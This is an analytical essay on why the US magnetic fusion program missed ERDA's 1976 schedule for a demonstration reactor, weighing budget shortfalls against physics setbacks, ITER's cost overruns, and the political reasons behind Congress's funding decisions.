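The Mirror Fusion Test Facility at Livermore, California, was the largest magnetic mirror ever built and cost $372 million. When the government cut energy research in the 1980s, it canceled the money to run the machine but kept the money to finish it. The laboratory opened the facility on February 21, 1986, and promptly shut it down. Engineers had powered up the superconducting magnets, but nobody had used them to confine a plasma. Other researchers took parts from the machine for a year before the project was formally canceled.

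The large mirror machine, which never ran, is a striking example of waste but a less convincing example of lost time. By the early 1980s, a smaller machine that Livermore had built to test the same idea had problems serious enough to suggest that the large one would not work as predicted. Running the large machine might have taught physicists a good deal about mirrors, but it probably would not have brought a tokamak DEMO any closer.

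The Compact Ignition Tokamak was a more direct loss. It was meant to reach ignition, so it would have filled much of the role of the ignition test reactor that Logic III scheduled for completion in 1985. Congress paid for preliminary planning but in 1988 refused all the construction money the department had requested, citing the federal budget. The department canceled the machine a few years later, with congressional consent. Dean judged in 2004 that magnetic fusion would probably have achieved ignition by then if the department had built it.

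The cancellation also undid a second official schedule. In 1990 an advisory committee told the Secretary of Energy to aim for a DEMO in 2025. According to Dean, the committee assumed that the department would build the ignition machine in the early 1990s and that the yearly budget would rise from $318 million in 1990 to $620 million in 1996. The program actually received $244 million in 1996. After inflation, even $620 million would have been no more than the program's 1978 budget, so the government was by then underfunding a much less ambitious plan than Logic III.

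In 1992 Congress let the department begin preliminary work on the Tokamak Physics Experiment, a successor to TFTR that would have run continuously instead of in short pulses. A year later, Senate appropriators worried that the investment would be wasted unless other countries committed to building ITER, the much larger international tokamak the United States was helping to design. The fiscal 1996 budget cut ended the Tokamak Physics Experiment.

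Rowberg's text puts that cut at 40%, but the tables in the same document show the appropriation falling from $372.6 million to $244.1 million, a cut of 34%, or 36% after inflation. The drop reached 40% in constant dollars only in the following year. Congress also told the department to stop working to a schedule and concentrate on the underlying science. The department closed TFTR in 1997 and left ITER in 1998. A 1996 advisory report had already laid out a new program with no target date for a DEMO.

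After that, the government no longer aimed to build a DEMO by any particular date, and the program's managers were doing roughly what Congress had asked, so it makes little sense to call the program late.

### The budget since 1998

Dean reported that funding stayed essentially flat in the years after the cut, even though a presidential panel recommended raising it to $328 million by 2003. The United States rejoined ITER in January 2003. *U.S. Fusion FY2021 Budgets* (2021) lists $671 million for the program in fiscal 2020, including $242 million for ITER. *U.S. Fusion Budgets* (2024) shows the total reaching $763 million in 2023 and $790 million in 2024. The Department of Energy's *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists $790 million for 2025 and $806 million for 2026, then requests $755 million for 2027, with ITER's share falling from $171 million to $78 million.

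These sums are records only before adjusting for inflation. The Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026) treats $30 million in 1971 as equal to $180.4 million in 2024. Combined with Rowberg's figures for the 1970s, this means dividing 2024 dollars by about 3.6 to get fiscal-1978 dollars. The 2024 budget then comes to about $218 million, more than twice the 1998 level but only two-thirds of what Congress paid in 1978. The 2026 budget comes to about $220 million, even ignoring inflation since 2024. Consumer prices have risen faster than the index behind this conversion, and by that measure the 2024 budget is worth only about $165 million.

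From 1978 to 2000, Congress appropriated $4.7 billion in the plan's dollars. Even if it had appropriated the 2026 amount every year since, which is a generous assumption, the total would be only about $10.5 billion. That is two-thirds of the cost of Logic III, so fifty years after the plan came out, the US government has not yet spent what ERDA said a DEMO would take.

Private investors have recently put large sums into fusion. Fusion companies raised nearly $9 billion between 2021 and 2025, according to an industry survey cited by the Congressional Research Service. That is about $2.5 billion in fiscal-1978 dollars, not far below the $2.8 billion planned under Logic III for its first five years. The comparison is loose, since the money is spread over many competing companies and designs, and they start from a much better understanding of plasmas than ERDA had. But if shortage of money was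 the main obstacle, progress toward a power plant should now speed up. Paz-Soldan expects it to, with a credible path to pilot plants on a "decadal timescale".

### What the budget record can support

The missed dates do not refute the forecast. After the first year or two, Congress never came close to funding Logic III, and Logics IV and V called for even larger early budgets, so their dates of 1998, 1993 and 1990 all depended on money that never arrived. Logic II is less clear-cut, because Congress provided the required funding for three years and came within about a sixth of the required total over eight years, before falling far short. Missing its date of 2005 does not refute the forecast either, but until about 1980 the program had roughly the money that one of ERDA's schedules required.

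The budget totals suggest that low funding caused some of the delay, and the construction figures are stronger evidence. ERDA expected a DEMO to cost $1.2 billion to build, after another $1.7 billion for the three reactors leading up to it. The department spent around $20 million on construction in 1985, and at that rate it could not have built those machines however well the physics was going. A program with no new large tokamak after TFTR very likely moved more slowly than one with several would have.

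ERDA estimated that dropping from Logic III to Logic II would delay the program by seven years. Its plan gives no date for funding below Logic II, so it can't be used to estimate the delay from deeper cuts. Some of the cuts may also have been made because of disappointing results, as possibly happened with the mirror machine. In that case, part of the delay that looks financial had technical causes.

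The budget record cannot show that full funding would have delivered a DEMO on time. Congress could have appropriated the same sums whether a fully funded Logic III would have produced a DEMO in 1998 or in 2020, so the appropriations alone give no reason to favor either date. If legislators cut budgets partly because fusion looked unpromising, the cuts are slight evidence for the later date. Congress never provided 71% of the Logic III funding, but the size of that shortfall does not indicate what the money would have achieved.

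## The case that full funding would not have met the dates

Critics of the 1976 plan think its dates would have slipped even if Congress had fully funded it, because ERDA underestimated how hard the physics was and how much the machines would cost. The US government funded parts of the plan, and other governments funded similar machines. These projects provide some evidence of how good ERDA's assumptions were.

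### How TFTR compared with its plan

The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton was the only machine in Logic III's main tokamak sequence that the government built.

| | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | $228 million, including expected inflation | about $314 million |
| First operation | mid-1981 | December 1982 |
| First deuterium-tritium runs | no separate date | December 1993 |
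| Beam heating | 20 megawatts | up to 40 megawatts |
| Best *Q* | above 1, in 1981 | 0.27, in 1994 |

The target for *Q* comes from *Fusion* (1979), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. GAO summarized the plan as aiming for "scientific feasibility", meaning more fusion energy out than heating energy in, by 1981 under Logics II through V. ERDA's own objectives for TFTR required only a temperature of 5 to 10 keV and an *nτ* of at least 10¹³ seconds per cubic centimeter. TFTR exceeded both figures but still fell well short of breakeven.

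Princeton's engineers did fairly well on cost and schedule. Prices rose much faster in the late 1970s than planners had expected, so after inflation the engineers probably built TFTR for close to the estimate. It started about 18 months late. Officials told GAO that limited funding, with shortfalls in 1977 and 1978, had pushed its completion from June 1980 to March 1982. But ERDA was already giving mid-1981 as the date in July 1976, so those shortfalls can't explain the whole delay.

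According to GAO, the fusion office received 7% less than it had requested for fiscal 1977 and 28% less for 1978. Its managers responded by cutting reactor engineering by 22% in the first year and 33% in the second, while protecting theory and plasma physics. The physics results are therefore a reasonable test of ERDA's assumptions, but the engineering results are a much poorer one because the government never paid for most of the engineering work.

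The expected date for breakeven was also slipping before budgets fell. In 1973 officials called the program slightly ahead of schedule and expected breakeven in the late 1970s. By 1979 they expected it in the mid-1980s. The fusion budget grew fast for most of that time, so lack of money is a weak explanation for the delay. Building a machine takes years after the money arrives, but the forecasters knew that. In 1987 the expected date was 1990, according to *Starpower*, a fusion study by the Office of Technology Assessment, but TFTR never reached breakeven.

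### What strong heating did to confinement

Around 1981, experiments on several tokamaks showed that a plasma loses heat faster when physicists heat it harder. The confinement time *τ* is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the heating power *P*, so quadrupling the power cuts *τ* in half.

The heat stored in a plasma is *W* = *Pτ*, and at the temperatures that matter, fusion power grows roughly as *W*². If *τ* stayed fixed, fusion power would grow as *P*², and *Q*, which is fusion power divided by *P*, would grow in proportion to *P*. A machine that fell short of breakeven could then get there with more beams. But if *τ* falls as 1/√*P*, then *W* grows only as √*P*, fusion power grows only as *P*, and *Q* stays the same.

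In February 1982 Fritz Wagner and colleagues, working on the ASDEX tokamak in West Germany, discovered a partial solution to this problem. Above a certain heating power, the plasma's edge suddenly began to hold heat much better, and *τ* roughly doubled. Physicists call this state H-mode, for high confinement. By the same arithmetic, doubling *τ* at a given heating power doubles *W* and quadruples *Q*. H-mode didn't remove the penalty for stronger heating, and it made the plasma's edge prone to bursts that can damage the wall. But it made a tokamak reactor of tolerable size plausible again.

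These discoveries came at an awkward time for the plan. ERDA had scheduled its review of the tokamak for 1979, and on the evidence available that year the tokamak would probably have done well, with a rating of "good" for physics and "fair" for engineering. The Princeton Large Torus had just reached 60 million degrees and then more than 70 million. Officials told GAO that the Princeton results had done much to settle how confinement would change in larger machines.

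ERDA defined its grades in a companion volume, but its chart for the theta pinch shows how it meant to use them. "Good" physics with "fair" engineering led to the reference path, and "fair" grades for both led to the pessimistic one. If ERDA treated tokamaks the same way, the 1979 review would have put the program on the path to a DEMO in 1998. Work on the $400 million prototype would have begun about two years before physicists learned that heating worsens confinement.

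A review in late 1981 would probably have rated the physics "fair" at best, which would have meant the pessimistic path and a DEMO in 2005. Some reviewers might well have rated it "poor", in which case there would have been no DEMO date. The discovery of H-mode would have ruled out "poor" within a year or so, but other laboratories needed several years to reproduce it and find out whether it worked in large machines, so "fair" is the best guess for most of the early 1980s.

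Later judgments also suggest that physicists knew too little to meet the plan's dates. OTA wrote in 1987 that "until recently" physicists had not known enough to confidently design a machine that would supply fusion power for engineering tests. Under Logic III, work on such a machine would have begun in 1982. FPAC (1990), the committee that proposed a DEMO by 2025, thought the program would be technically ready during the 1990s to build a tokamak that produced significant fusion power. Both judgments describe a program with a shrinking budget, so they can't show that physicists would have learned enough just as late with more money. The heating problem is better evidence, because physicists encountered it within a few years of getting powerful beams, while budgets were still near their peak.

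### The backup designs

Researchers built and tested magnetic mirrors and theta pinches, ERDA's main backups to the tokamak. They also tested the Elmo Bumpy Torus, a ring of mirrors joined end to end so that particles leaving one enter the next.

| Design | Main US machines | Result | Why work stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mirror | 2XIIB, Tandem Mirror Experiment, Mirror Fusion Test Facility | Simple mirrors could barely return the power put in, and an improved version ran into trouble | Physics and budget cuts |
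| Toroidal theta pinch | Scyllac | Plasma reached the wall within a tiny fraction of a second | Mainly physics |
| Elmo Bumpy Torus | EBT-I, EBT-S | Confinement worse than early results suggested | Mainly physics |

Mirrors had the best chance of the three. In a simple mirror, collisions leave some particles moving almost straight along the field, and those escape through the ends. Reshaping the field can stop the plasma from escaping sideways, but OTA concluded that even the improved version could not produce net power. In the late 1970s physicists proposed the tandem mirror, a long tube with a small mirror plugging each end. Livermore rebuilt its plans around it, and the smaller test machine ran into the problems described earlier. The large machine never ran, so nobody can say how much of the mirror's failure was due to physics.

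The theta pinch is a clearer case. Scyllac, at Los Alamos, bent a theta pinch into a ring, and its plasma kept drifting into the wall. In 1976 ERDA was relying on fast electronic feedback to hold the plasma in place and hoped that a later machine's wall would do this better. Los Alamos shut Scyllac down in 1977. A straight theta pinch avoids the drift but leaks plasma from its ends, and ERDA calculated that a reactor without some way to plug them would be "many kilometers" long. By September 1979 the toroidal theta pinch was no longer on the list of alternatives that officials gave GAO. Congress was still paying about as much as Logic II required, so a general collapse in funding cannot explain why the toroidal theta pinch was dropped, although managers who had received less than they asked for had a motive to drop their weakest project.

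In 1979 the Elmo Bumpy Torus was the only alternative that the department rated ready for a "proof-of-principle" test. Oak Ridge had shown that its plasma was stable, but only at 2 to 6 trillion particles per cubic centimeter, whereas a reactor would need about 100 trillion. Later measurements suggested that the rings of fast electrons meant to stabilize the plasma were weaker, and that heat was leaking out faster, than researchers had thought. The department gave up on the design in the mid-1980s, and OTA did not include it in its 1987 list of concepts.

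Lack of money did end some other lines of research. OTA reported that Los Alamos stopped work in 1987 on the spheromak, a compact design with no magnets through its center, because of "fiscal constraints", and that a Princeton spheromak was to close in 1988. The American program had also abandoned the stellarator, a ring-shaped device that uses complicated external magnets instead of a large current in the plasma. Soviet, European and Japanese researchers kept working on stellarators, and their results were good enough that the United States returned to them in the 1980s. In 1999, by one common measure of confinement, the stellarator fell short of what a reactor needs by a factor of about 1,000, the tokamak by about 20, and the mirror by at least 100,000.

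Those figures come from *Commentaries on Criticisms of Magnetic Fusion* (Stacey 1999), a defense of the program by a nuclear engineer at Georgia Tech. They suggest that ERDA chose the right leading design but the wrong backups. ERDA did not draw up a schedule for the stellarator as an alternative. More money would have kept more designs in development, but the backups meant to keep the plan on schedule could not have done so.

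### Europe and Japan

Europe also built a large tokamak, the Joint European Torus (JET) in England, and Japan built JT-60. Both had roughly the same purpose as the American TFTR, to study plasmas close to reactor conditions.

| | TFTR | JET | JT-60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected start | mid-1981 | 1982 | 1982 |
| Actual start | December 1982 | June 1983 | April 1985 |
| First tritium experiments | 1993 | 1991 | none |
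| Best *Q* | 0.27 | about 0.67 | 1.25, calculated |

JT-60 never used tritium. Its figure, from an upgraded version of the machine, is an estimate of what a deuterium plasma would have produced if half the fuel had been tritium. JET has held the record for an actual deuterium-tritium plasma in a tokamak since 1997. It later produced more total energy in longer pulses, but closed in 2023 without having reached breakeven.

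The US budget cuts do not explain the results of JET in Europe and JT-60 in Japan. Stacey noted that fusion budgets in Europe and Japan were growing in the 1990s while the American budget fell. Those programs got better results than Princeton, but they also started late, missed breakeven in practice and built no power reactor afterward. JET reached a higher *Q* than TFTR because it was larger and could run with a D-shaped plasma in H-mode, but this better hardware did not bring the European program close to ERDA's schedule.

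The United States accounted for about a third of the world's fusion effort in 1976. At American costs, the other two-thirds was worth about $360 million a year in fiscal-1978 dollars. If other countries had held that level from 1978 to 1998, their work would have been worth about $7.6 billion. Adding the $4.5 billion that Congress appropriated gives a rough total of $12 billion, or nearly four-fifths of the cost of Logic III.

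So the world may have spent not much less than ERDA wanted, without getting a DEMO. This weakens the claim that fusion research was underfunded everywhere. But it doesn't test Logic III, because the money paid for several national programs that built similar machines at about the same time, and no government used its share to start a prototype power reactor before the experiments then under way had finished. The estimate also leaves out the collapse of Soviet science budgets after 1991 and the growth in Europe and Japan.

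### ITER and the price of a power reactor

ITER, under construction in southern France, is the closest thing to the Experimental Power Reactor that ERDA wanted by 1991. Seven partners are paying for it: China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. They want it to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a *Q* of 10. Unlike ERDA's reactor, ITER will not generate electricity.

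The partners signed their agreement in 2006 and have revised the schedule several times since:

| Schedule issued | First operation | Deuterium-tritium operation |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | – |
| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 |

The dates in ITER's 2024 schedule are not quite comparable with the earlier ones, because its managers dropped a brief first test and chose to start with a more complete machine that could do useful research immediately. Even so, the planned date for burning tritium was twelve years later in the 2024 schedule than in the 2010 one.

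ITER's estimated cost rose from about €5 billion in 2006 to around €25 billion, including an extra €5 billion that its managers announced in 2024. The total is uncertain because the partners supply most of the parts and don't have to reveal what they paid. In 2018 the US Department of Energy put the full cost at $65 billion, which ITER's managers disputed.

ERDA expected its Experimental Power Reactor to cost $800 million. ITER's cost of €25 billion is about $27 billion at 2024 exchange rates, or $5.6 billion to $7.5 billion in fiscal-1978 dollars, depending on the price index. That is seven to nine times ERDA's figure, even though ERDA's reactor was supposed to do more than ITER.

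Defenders of fusion reply that ITER is expensive because of how the partners run it. Each wanted its own industry to learn how to build the difficult parts, so they divided up components that a single manufacturer could have made. South Korea and Europe each make sections of the vacuum vessel, for example. The partners spent years arguing over where to build ITER, and any change to the design can affect contracts in several countries. The pandemic also interrupted deliveries and work on the site.

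But some of the delays had little to do with diplomacy. Engineers found that the edges of some vacuum vessel sections were too misaligned to weld, and that cooling pipes on the thermal shields had cracked from corrosion. In 2022 the French nuclear regulator held up assembly, partly over radiation shielding. A national program might have managed the repairs better, but it would still have had to make very large parts that nobody had made before.

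The estimates from before construction help to separate the two explanations. In 1998 ITER's designers put the cost of an earlier, larger version at nearly $6 billion in 1989 prices. They then shrank it, and in 2001 they estimated about $2.8 billion for something close to the current machine. That is roughly $1.6 billion in fiscal-1978 dollars, twice ERDA's figure, and the partners had not yet ordered any parts. By then, according to Stacey, the engineering design had taken about 1,500 working years and the supporting research had cost $800 million. Adjusted for inflation, that research alone would have used up more than 40% of ERDA's budget for the whole reactor.

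ERDA's cost estimate was therefore probably too low by at least a factor of two, for reasons unrelated to seven-party management. The cost increase since 2001 is larger, but the partners' arrangements could explain much of it.

The effect on the plan depends heavily on which factor is right. ERDA estimated that Logic III's prototype, engineering test reactor, experimental power reactor and DEMO would cost $2.9 billion in total. If they had cost twice that, the cost of Logic III would have risen by 19%, which a determined Congress might have accepted. If they had cost seven times the estimate, Logic III's cost would have more than doubled. In either case, if Congress had paid exactly what ERDA asked for, the program would have run out of money before the DEMO was finished.

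ERDA was about right on the size of the plasma, though it had a poor idea of what the machine would cost. It expected reactor plasmas with a radius of 2 to 4 meters and a current of about 10 million amperes. ITER's will have a radius of 2 meters and a current of 15 million amperes.

Governments and investors are now funding other routes to fusion. Private companies have raised roughly $10 billion. A US official estimated in 2024 that China was spending about $1.5 billion a year on fusion, and in 2025 Chinese state companies set up a new fusion company in Shanghai with about $2 billion in capital. In fiscal-1978 dollars, $1.5 billion is around $400 million, close to what Logic III required in its first year. As of late 2026, no fusion plant produces net electricity. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the best-funded private fusion company, planned to run its SPARC tokamak in 2025 and later moved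 the date to 2027. That delay is small by the standards of fusion, but the company had raised billions of dollars, so a shortage of money is not an obvious cause.

### Whether a DEMO would have been worth copying

Some critics accepted that physicists might get a reactor to work but doubted that anyone would buy one. Lawrence Lidsky, a nuclear engineer at MIT who had worked on fusion for about twenty years, wrote in *Technology Review* in October 1983 that "even if the fusion program produces a reactor, no one will want it". (Stacey dates the article to 1981.)

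Lidsky's main objection was to the neutrons from deuterium-tritium fuel, which damage the reactor. A thick layer of material has to absorb their energy and protect the magnets. Lidsky allowed 2 to 3 meters for the radius of the plasma, up to a meter for the blanket that captures heat and breeds tritium, up to a meter for shielding and another meter for magnets. This added up to a ring of machinery about 5 meters in radius, which would produce less power for its size than a fission reactor and be harder to repair. He wanted researchers to look for fusion reactions that release few or no neutrons.

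Stacey replied that physicists had since found ways to run a tokamak with better confinement and higher pressure, so a plasma radius of 1 meter might be enough. He also said that new alloys would last longer under neutron bombardment, and that a complex reactor could still be reliable, as modern airliners are. He argued against Lidsky's alternative of using a different fuel because, at the same plasma pressure, any other fuel would yield 50 to 100 times less power than deuterium-tritium. And without neutrons to carry most of the energy deep into the blanket, up to five times as much heat would have to pass through the reactor's inner wall.

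Lidsky's alternative does look worse than what he was criticizing. But Stacey's numbers support the 1976 plan less than they support fusion in general. ERDA had defined a DEMO as a plant that produced power at a competitive price, but Stacey projected that in the middle of the 21st century electricity from a tokamak would cost about 50% more than electricity from an advanced fission plant and about twice as much as electricity from natural gas. Those figures included improved ways of running a tokamak that physicists had discovered during the previous decade, which halved the projected cost. Without them, fusion electricity would have cost about three times as much as fission electricity.

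Under Logic III, engineers would have designed an experimental power reactor in the mid-1980s, before work on the DEMO started in 1991. They would have had to use the older physics and probably a stainless steel inner wall, which Stacey expected to need replacing about once a year. A plant like that could have started up in 1998 and still not met ERDA's definition of a DEMO.

Lack of money also played some part in this. ERDA planned to build an intense neutron source at Los Alamos by 1981, for about $25 million, to test materials under reactor conditions, but the laboratory never completed it. James Krumhansl, a physicist at Cornell, complained in 1997 that support for research on fusion materials was "totally inadequate", and Stacey agreed that funding did not match the difficulty of the problem. Better alloys might have been ready earlier if the government had paid for the machines to test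 them.

Robert Hirsch had started the work on the 1976 plan and led the program when it committed to the tokamak. In 1997, however, he and two colleagues argued that tokamaks could not meet the standards that electric utilities set for new power plants. They cited an estimate that a fusion reactor's core would cost 30 times as much as a fission reactor's, and they wanted the program to turn to smaller machines and other fuels.

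Stacey thought the factor of 30 was probably an unfair comparison, and pointed out that the core is usually less than 10% of the direct cost of a fission plant. But if the factor is even roughly right, a fusion plant would still cost much more. If the core is 7% of the cost of a fission plant and everything else costs the same for fusion, the fusion plant costs 0.93 + 30 × 0.07 = 3.0 times as much. In the debate that followed, Chauncey Starr, a former president of the utilities' research institute, similarly put the capital cost of a recent tokamak design at three or more times that of a fission plant. Stacey replied that the projected price of electricity was only 50% higher, which is hard to reconcile with Starr's figure because construction is most of the cost of nuclear power.

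Starr had spent his career in fission and Stacey in fusion, so neither was disinterested. Starr said that fission engineers had once been just as optimistic on the basis of paper designs. That point has held up, since ITER has shown how much the price of a fusion machine can rise when it has to be built. But Hirsch's proposed replacement was itself at most a paper design. As Stacey noted, physicists had been trying alternatives for decades, and most had failed in the laboratory.

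### How much faster funding could have helped

Supporters of the plan rightly point out that slow funding makes machines more expensive, so underfunding caused some of the overruns. Officials told GAO that tight budgets would delay TFTR and raise its final cost. But in ERDA's own accounts, the slow Logic II cost only about 10% more than Logic IV, which is far too little to explain a reactor that costs several times the estimate.

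The second reply is that a better-funded program would have found its problems sooner, because it could have run more machines at once and taken more risks. Dennis Whyte, a fusion scientist at MIT, makes a version of this argument in Inside Science's *Fusion Research and Risk-Taking in the 1970s* (2017). He says the oil crisis led researchers to build much more difficult machines and try untested ways of heating the plasma, and that the field no longer takes such risks.

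Full funding would probably not have revealed the main physics surprise, the effect of heating on confinement, much sooner. Physicists discovered it around 1981 on existing machines, and even under Logic III, TFTR was not supposed to start until that year. But a faster program could have saved years on H-mode, which nobody had predicted. More tokamaks of different shapes would have made an accidental discovery more likely, and more large machines in the mid-1980s would have shown sooner how H-mode behaves at scale.

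Moving faster carried its own risks. In June 1978 a group set up by the White House science office to review basic research criticized the fusion programs for "attempts to move ahead too rapidly" before they understood their existing results. That same month, a Department of Energy advisory group warned that it was too risky either to favor one design or to put off the engineering. GAO thought the department was right to concentrate on the leading design, although it agreed that broader research would reduce the risk. ERAB (1986), a board that advised the department on energy research, later worried that committing to the tokamak too early could delay a commercially attractive reactor if another design proved better. A fully funded Logic III would have committed to the tokamak much earlier and much more heavily.

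TFTR started 18 months late, and that delay can be used to estimate roughly how late a fully funded program would have been. If each of the three tokamaks that follow TFTR on the reference path had slipped by the same amount, the DEMO would have started in about 2003. The pessimistic path, which fits the physics of the early 1980s better, has four machines and a planned date of 2005, so the same slips would have delayed the DEMO to about 2011. TFTR's slip was partly financial, which makes these estimates too late. But TFTR was also the smallest and simplest machine in the sequence, and ITER's start has slipped by 18 years. A single delay that long would have pushed the DEMO into the 2010s or 2020s.

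Even with full funding, the plan would therefore very probably have missed its 1998 date, most likely by five to twenty-five years. It could still have produced a working experimental power reactor well before 2039, when ITER is due to burn tritium.

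## Whether low budgets followed from weak need and prospects

Presidents and Congress had reasons for how much they spent on fusion. People who blame the delay on missing money and people who blame it on hard physics both tend to overlook those reasons and treat the budget as an outside factor. If the government spent little because fusion looked remote, then the low funding and the delay partly share a cause, and the missing money explains less of the delay than it seems to.

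### How need and progress act on the budget

Expensive oil and good experimental results both tend to raise the fusion budget, as they did in the 1970s. The money then pays for machines that bring forward the date for fusion power.

Physics also affects the date directly. If a plasma leaks heat, the next machine has to be bigger and takes longer to design, whatever Congress pays. Discouraging physics results can therefore both lower the budget and delay the reactor, and anyone who looks only at budgets and dates will blame low funding for some of the delay that physics caused. The price of oil doesn't affect how a plasma behaves, so it can delay a reactor only by changing how much people spend and how urgently they work.

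Budgets also affect forecasts. An official with a small budget will honestly forecast a later date, which can then make fusion look like a poor use of money.

### Official estimates from 1974 to 1984

Rowberg traced what officials told Congress and how its committees reacted:

| Year | Official estimate | Years away | Response in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | DEMO no earlier than the late 1990s, instead of the mid-1990s | about 25 | Joint atomic energy committee authorized more money and ordered faster work |
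| 1976 | DEMO no earlier than 2005 to 2010 | 29 to 34 | Same committee rejected the delay and authorized more money |
| 1979 | DEMO in 1995 or 2000, depending on the budget | 16 to 21 | Congress adopted 2000 as a goal but did not fund it |
| 1984 | Practical fusion power in 40 to 50 years | 40 to 50 | House appropriators proposed cutting the request by $64 million |

The 1976 estimate is poor evidence that weak prospects lowered the budget. The administration had chosen a slower pace than Logic III, and Logic II already put the DEMO in 2005, so the late date followed from the small budget. Three years later, when a House committee asked about a faster program, the department again gave earlier dates. In the late 1970s the official date mostly depended on the pace officials assumed.

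The jump in 1984 is harder to explain that way. Part of it arose because the 1984 estimate was for practical fusion power, which would arrive some years after a DEMO. But 40 to 50 years from 1984 was 2024 to 2034, and Congress had only recently set 2000 as the date for the DEMO. Officials had either become less hopeful about the technology or stopped expecting the money.

The estimate also came before the deep cuts. House appropriators wanted to cut $64 million, or 13%, from the request for fiscal 1985, and Congress eventually cut $43 million. The administration then requested $390 million for fiscal 1986, down from $483 million the year before. This sequence is the best evidence that expecting a longer wait reduced fusion's funding. By 1984, though, the program was receiving less than half of what Logic III required, so officials may have based their estimate of 40 to 50 years partly on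 their budget.

Congress seems to have treated a delay as a reason to hurry when energy was urgent, but as a reason to save money when it wasn't. After news of delays in 1974 and 1976, when energy was a national worry, the joint committee offered more money, whereas House appropriators offered less in 1984. The comparison is imperfect because the joint committee could only authorize spending, while the appropriators helped decide it. But the final appropriations for fiscal 1975 and 1977 were also higher than the requests.

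### "Less urgency"

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Magnetic Fusion Program Plan* (February 1985) made fusion's lower priority official. In the preface, Alvin Trivelpiece, the department's director of energy research, wrote that there was now "less urgency" to build a fusion system by 2000, although the need for one had not diminished. He conceded that some problems had proved harder than expected, but thought researchers were making excellent progress on them. The planners saw "no premium on early deployment" and tied their schedule to how other energy sources fared. They set no date for a DEMO.

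They also stopped organizing the program around one large test facility because funding was unreliable. Congress votes money a year at a time, and a program spending most of its budget on one construction project has trouble absorbing a cut.

The Reagan administration believed that industry should pay to demonstrate new energy technology, which gave it another reason to spend less, unrelated to oil or plasmas. According to OTA, the department's 1983 fusion plan explicitly excluded a federally funded demonstration plant.

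This philosophy helped fusion at first. Rowberg reports that in 1981 the administration's first budget raised the fusion request from $396 million to $460 million and cut the request for renewable energy from $654 million to $242 million. No company would invest in something as distant as fusion, so the administration considered it a proper job for government. In 1984, House appropriators began to hold that remoteness against the program.

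### Outside events and the price of oil

Conn (1999), a fusion engineer at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Reflections on Fusion's History and Implications for Fusion's Future* that large rises and falls in American fusion funding always followed events outside the program. Conn thought good results had brought small increases and perhaps kept the budget from falling below a certain level, but had never produced a large and lasting rise.

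Conn's best example is laser fusion. From the mid-1980s its supporters asked for a laser big enough to ignite a fuel pellet, and the government kept refusing. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush halted underground nuclear tests. Weapons designers, who had opposed the laser because they preferred to spend the money on tests, now needed another way to study warheads and began to support it. The government approved the National Ignition Facility, and the laser fusion budget rose from about $200 million a year to more than $500 million. The experimental results were very good, in Conn's view, but did not decide the matter.

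Other episodes fit the thesis less well. In 1963 House appropriators recommended a 16% cut in fusion's operating budget because they were impatient with the research, according to OTA, and no outside event prompted them. Conn also credits the Geneva summit of November 1985, where Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed the project that became ITER, with protecting fusion budgets in the late 1980s. But Reagan's next fusion request was $333 million, down from $390 million. Conn had chaired the committee that restructured the program after the cuts of the mid-1990s, and it's comforting for people in a program that has been cut to think that outsiders caused its troubles.

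The fusion budget didn't follow the price of oil very closely either. Funding peaked in fiscal 1977 and had fallen 11% after inflation by 1980, while the Iranian revolution was helping to more than double the price of oil. The price slipped from about $35 a barrel in 1981 to about $29 in 1983, which Conn calls a collapse, but it didn't crash until 1986, after the administration had made its first big cut to the fusion request.

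High oil prices did not save fusion's budget in 1979, because fusion could not relieve an oil shortage that year or that decade. OTA reports that the new Department of Energy put more money into solar energy, conservation and switching from oil to coal, and saw no compelling reason to rush a fusion plant that the country would not need until well into the 21st century.

The department's first head of energy research also thought the fusion budget was too large for such uncertain prospects, and he commissioned an outside review, expecting it to recommend cuts. The reviewers praised the program and recommended no cuts. But in their June 1978 report they advised against building a successor to TFTR until someone made a convincing case that tokamaks could become attractive power plants. Logic III required work on that successor, the prototype reactor, to begin in 1979.

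This advice is the clearest sign that weak prospects held back the plan at a point that mattered for the 1998 date. The reviewers doubted that a tokamak would make a power plant worth buying, though they did not predict that tokamaks would fail as experiments. Lidsky later published much the same doubt.

### If cheap oil caused the cuts

Defenders of the 1976 plan can reasonably reply that budgets may have fallen because oil was cheap and the federal deficit was large. Those reasons are unrelated to plasma physics, so if they caused the decline, underfunding is a stronger excuse for the missed dates.

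The invented numbers used earlier to explain conditional forecasts show how much stronger. In that example, fusion was equally likely to be tractable or hard, and forcing the money through gave a 0.45 chance of a DEMO by 1998. Suppose Congress watches the experiments and then declines to pay in full. Its refusal is bad news about the physics, because the chance that fusion is tractable falls from 50% to

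0.10 / (0.10 + 0.40) = 20%.

The chance that full funding would have produced a DEMO on time falls too, to

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24.

If Congress considers only the price of oil, its refusal to fund the plan isn't evidence about the physics, and the chance stays at 0.45. The cuts are then no reason to trust the forecast less, though this doesn't show that the forecast was right.

The record after 1985 supports the reply fairly well. OTA wrote in 1987 that fusion's decline over the previous decade "has not resulted from poor technical performance" or from a gloomier view of its prospects. Tokamaks' power gain had risen more than 10,000-fold in 15 years, according to *A Plan for the Development of Magnetic Fusion Energy* (Baldwin, Brolin and colleagues, 1990), a proposal by eight leaders of fusion laboratories and companies, including Dean. Yet between fiscal 1985 and 1990 the budget fell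 by 36% after inflation.

Rowberg, one of OTA's outside reviewers, later gave a different explanation. He wrote that support declined when oil prices fell and people realized that a power plant was much further away than they had believed in the late 1970s. Both accounts can be true, because experiments can improve while the estimated wait for a power plant gets longer, and Congress seems to have cared more about the wait.

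The most useful evidence would be budget papers in which officials gave their reasons at the time, especially for the slow pace of the late 1970s and the lower request for fiscal 1986. Comparisons with other programs help a little. If poor prospects caused the cuts, fusion should have lost more funding than other energy research. In the early 1980s it lost less than solar, fossil and fission research, although the administration's views about industry explain much of that.

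Fusion budgets in Europe and Japan grew in the 1990s while the American one shrank, although all three faced the same world oil price. Countries that import most of their energy have more reason to keep funding fusion, but the contrast still suggests that cheap oil alone was not enough to cause the American cuts.

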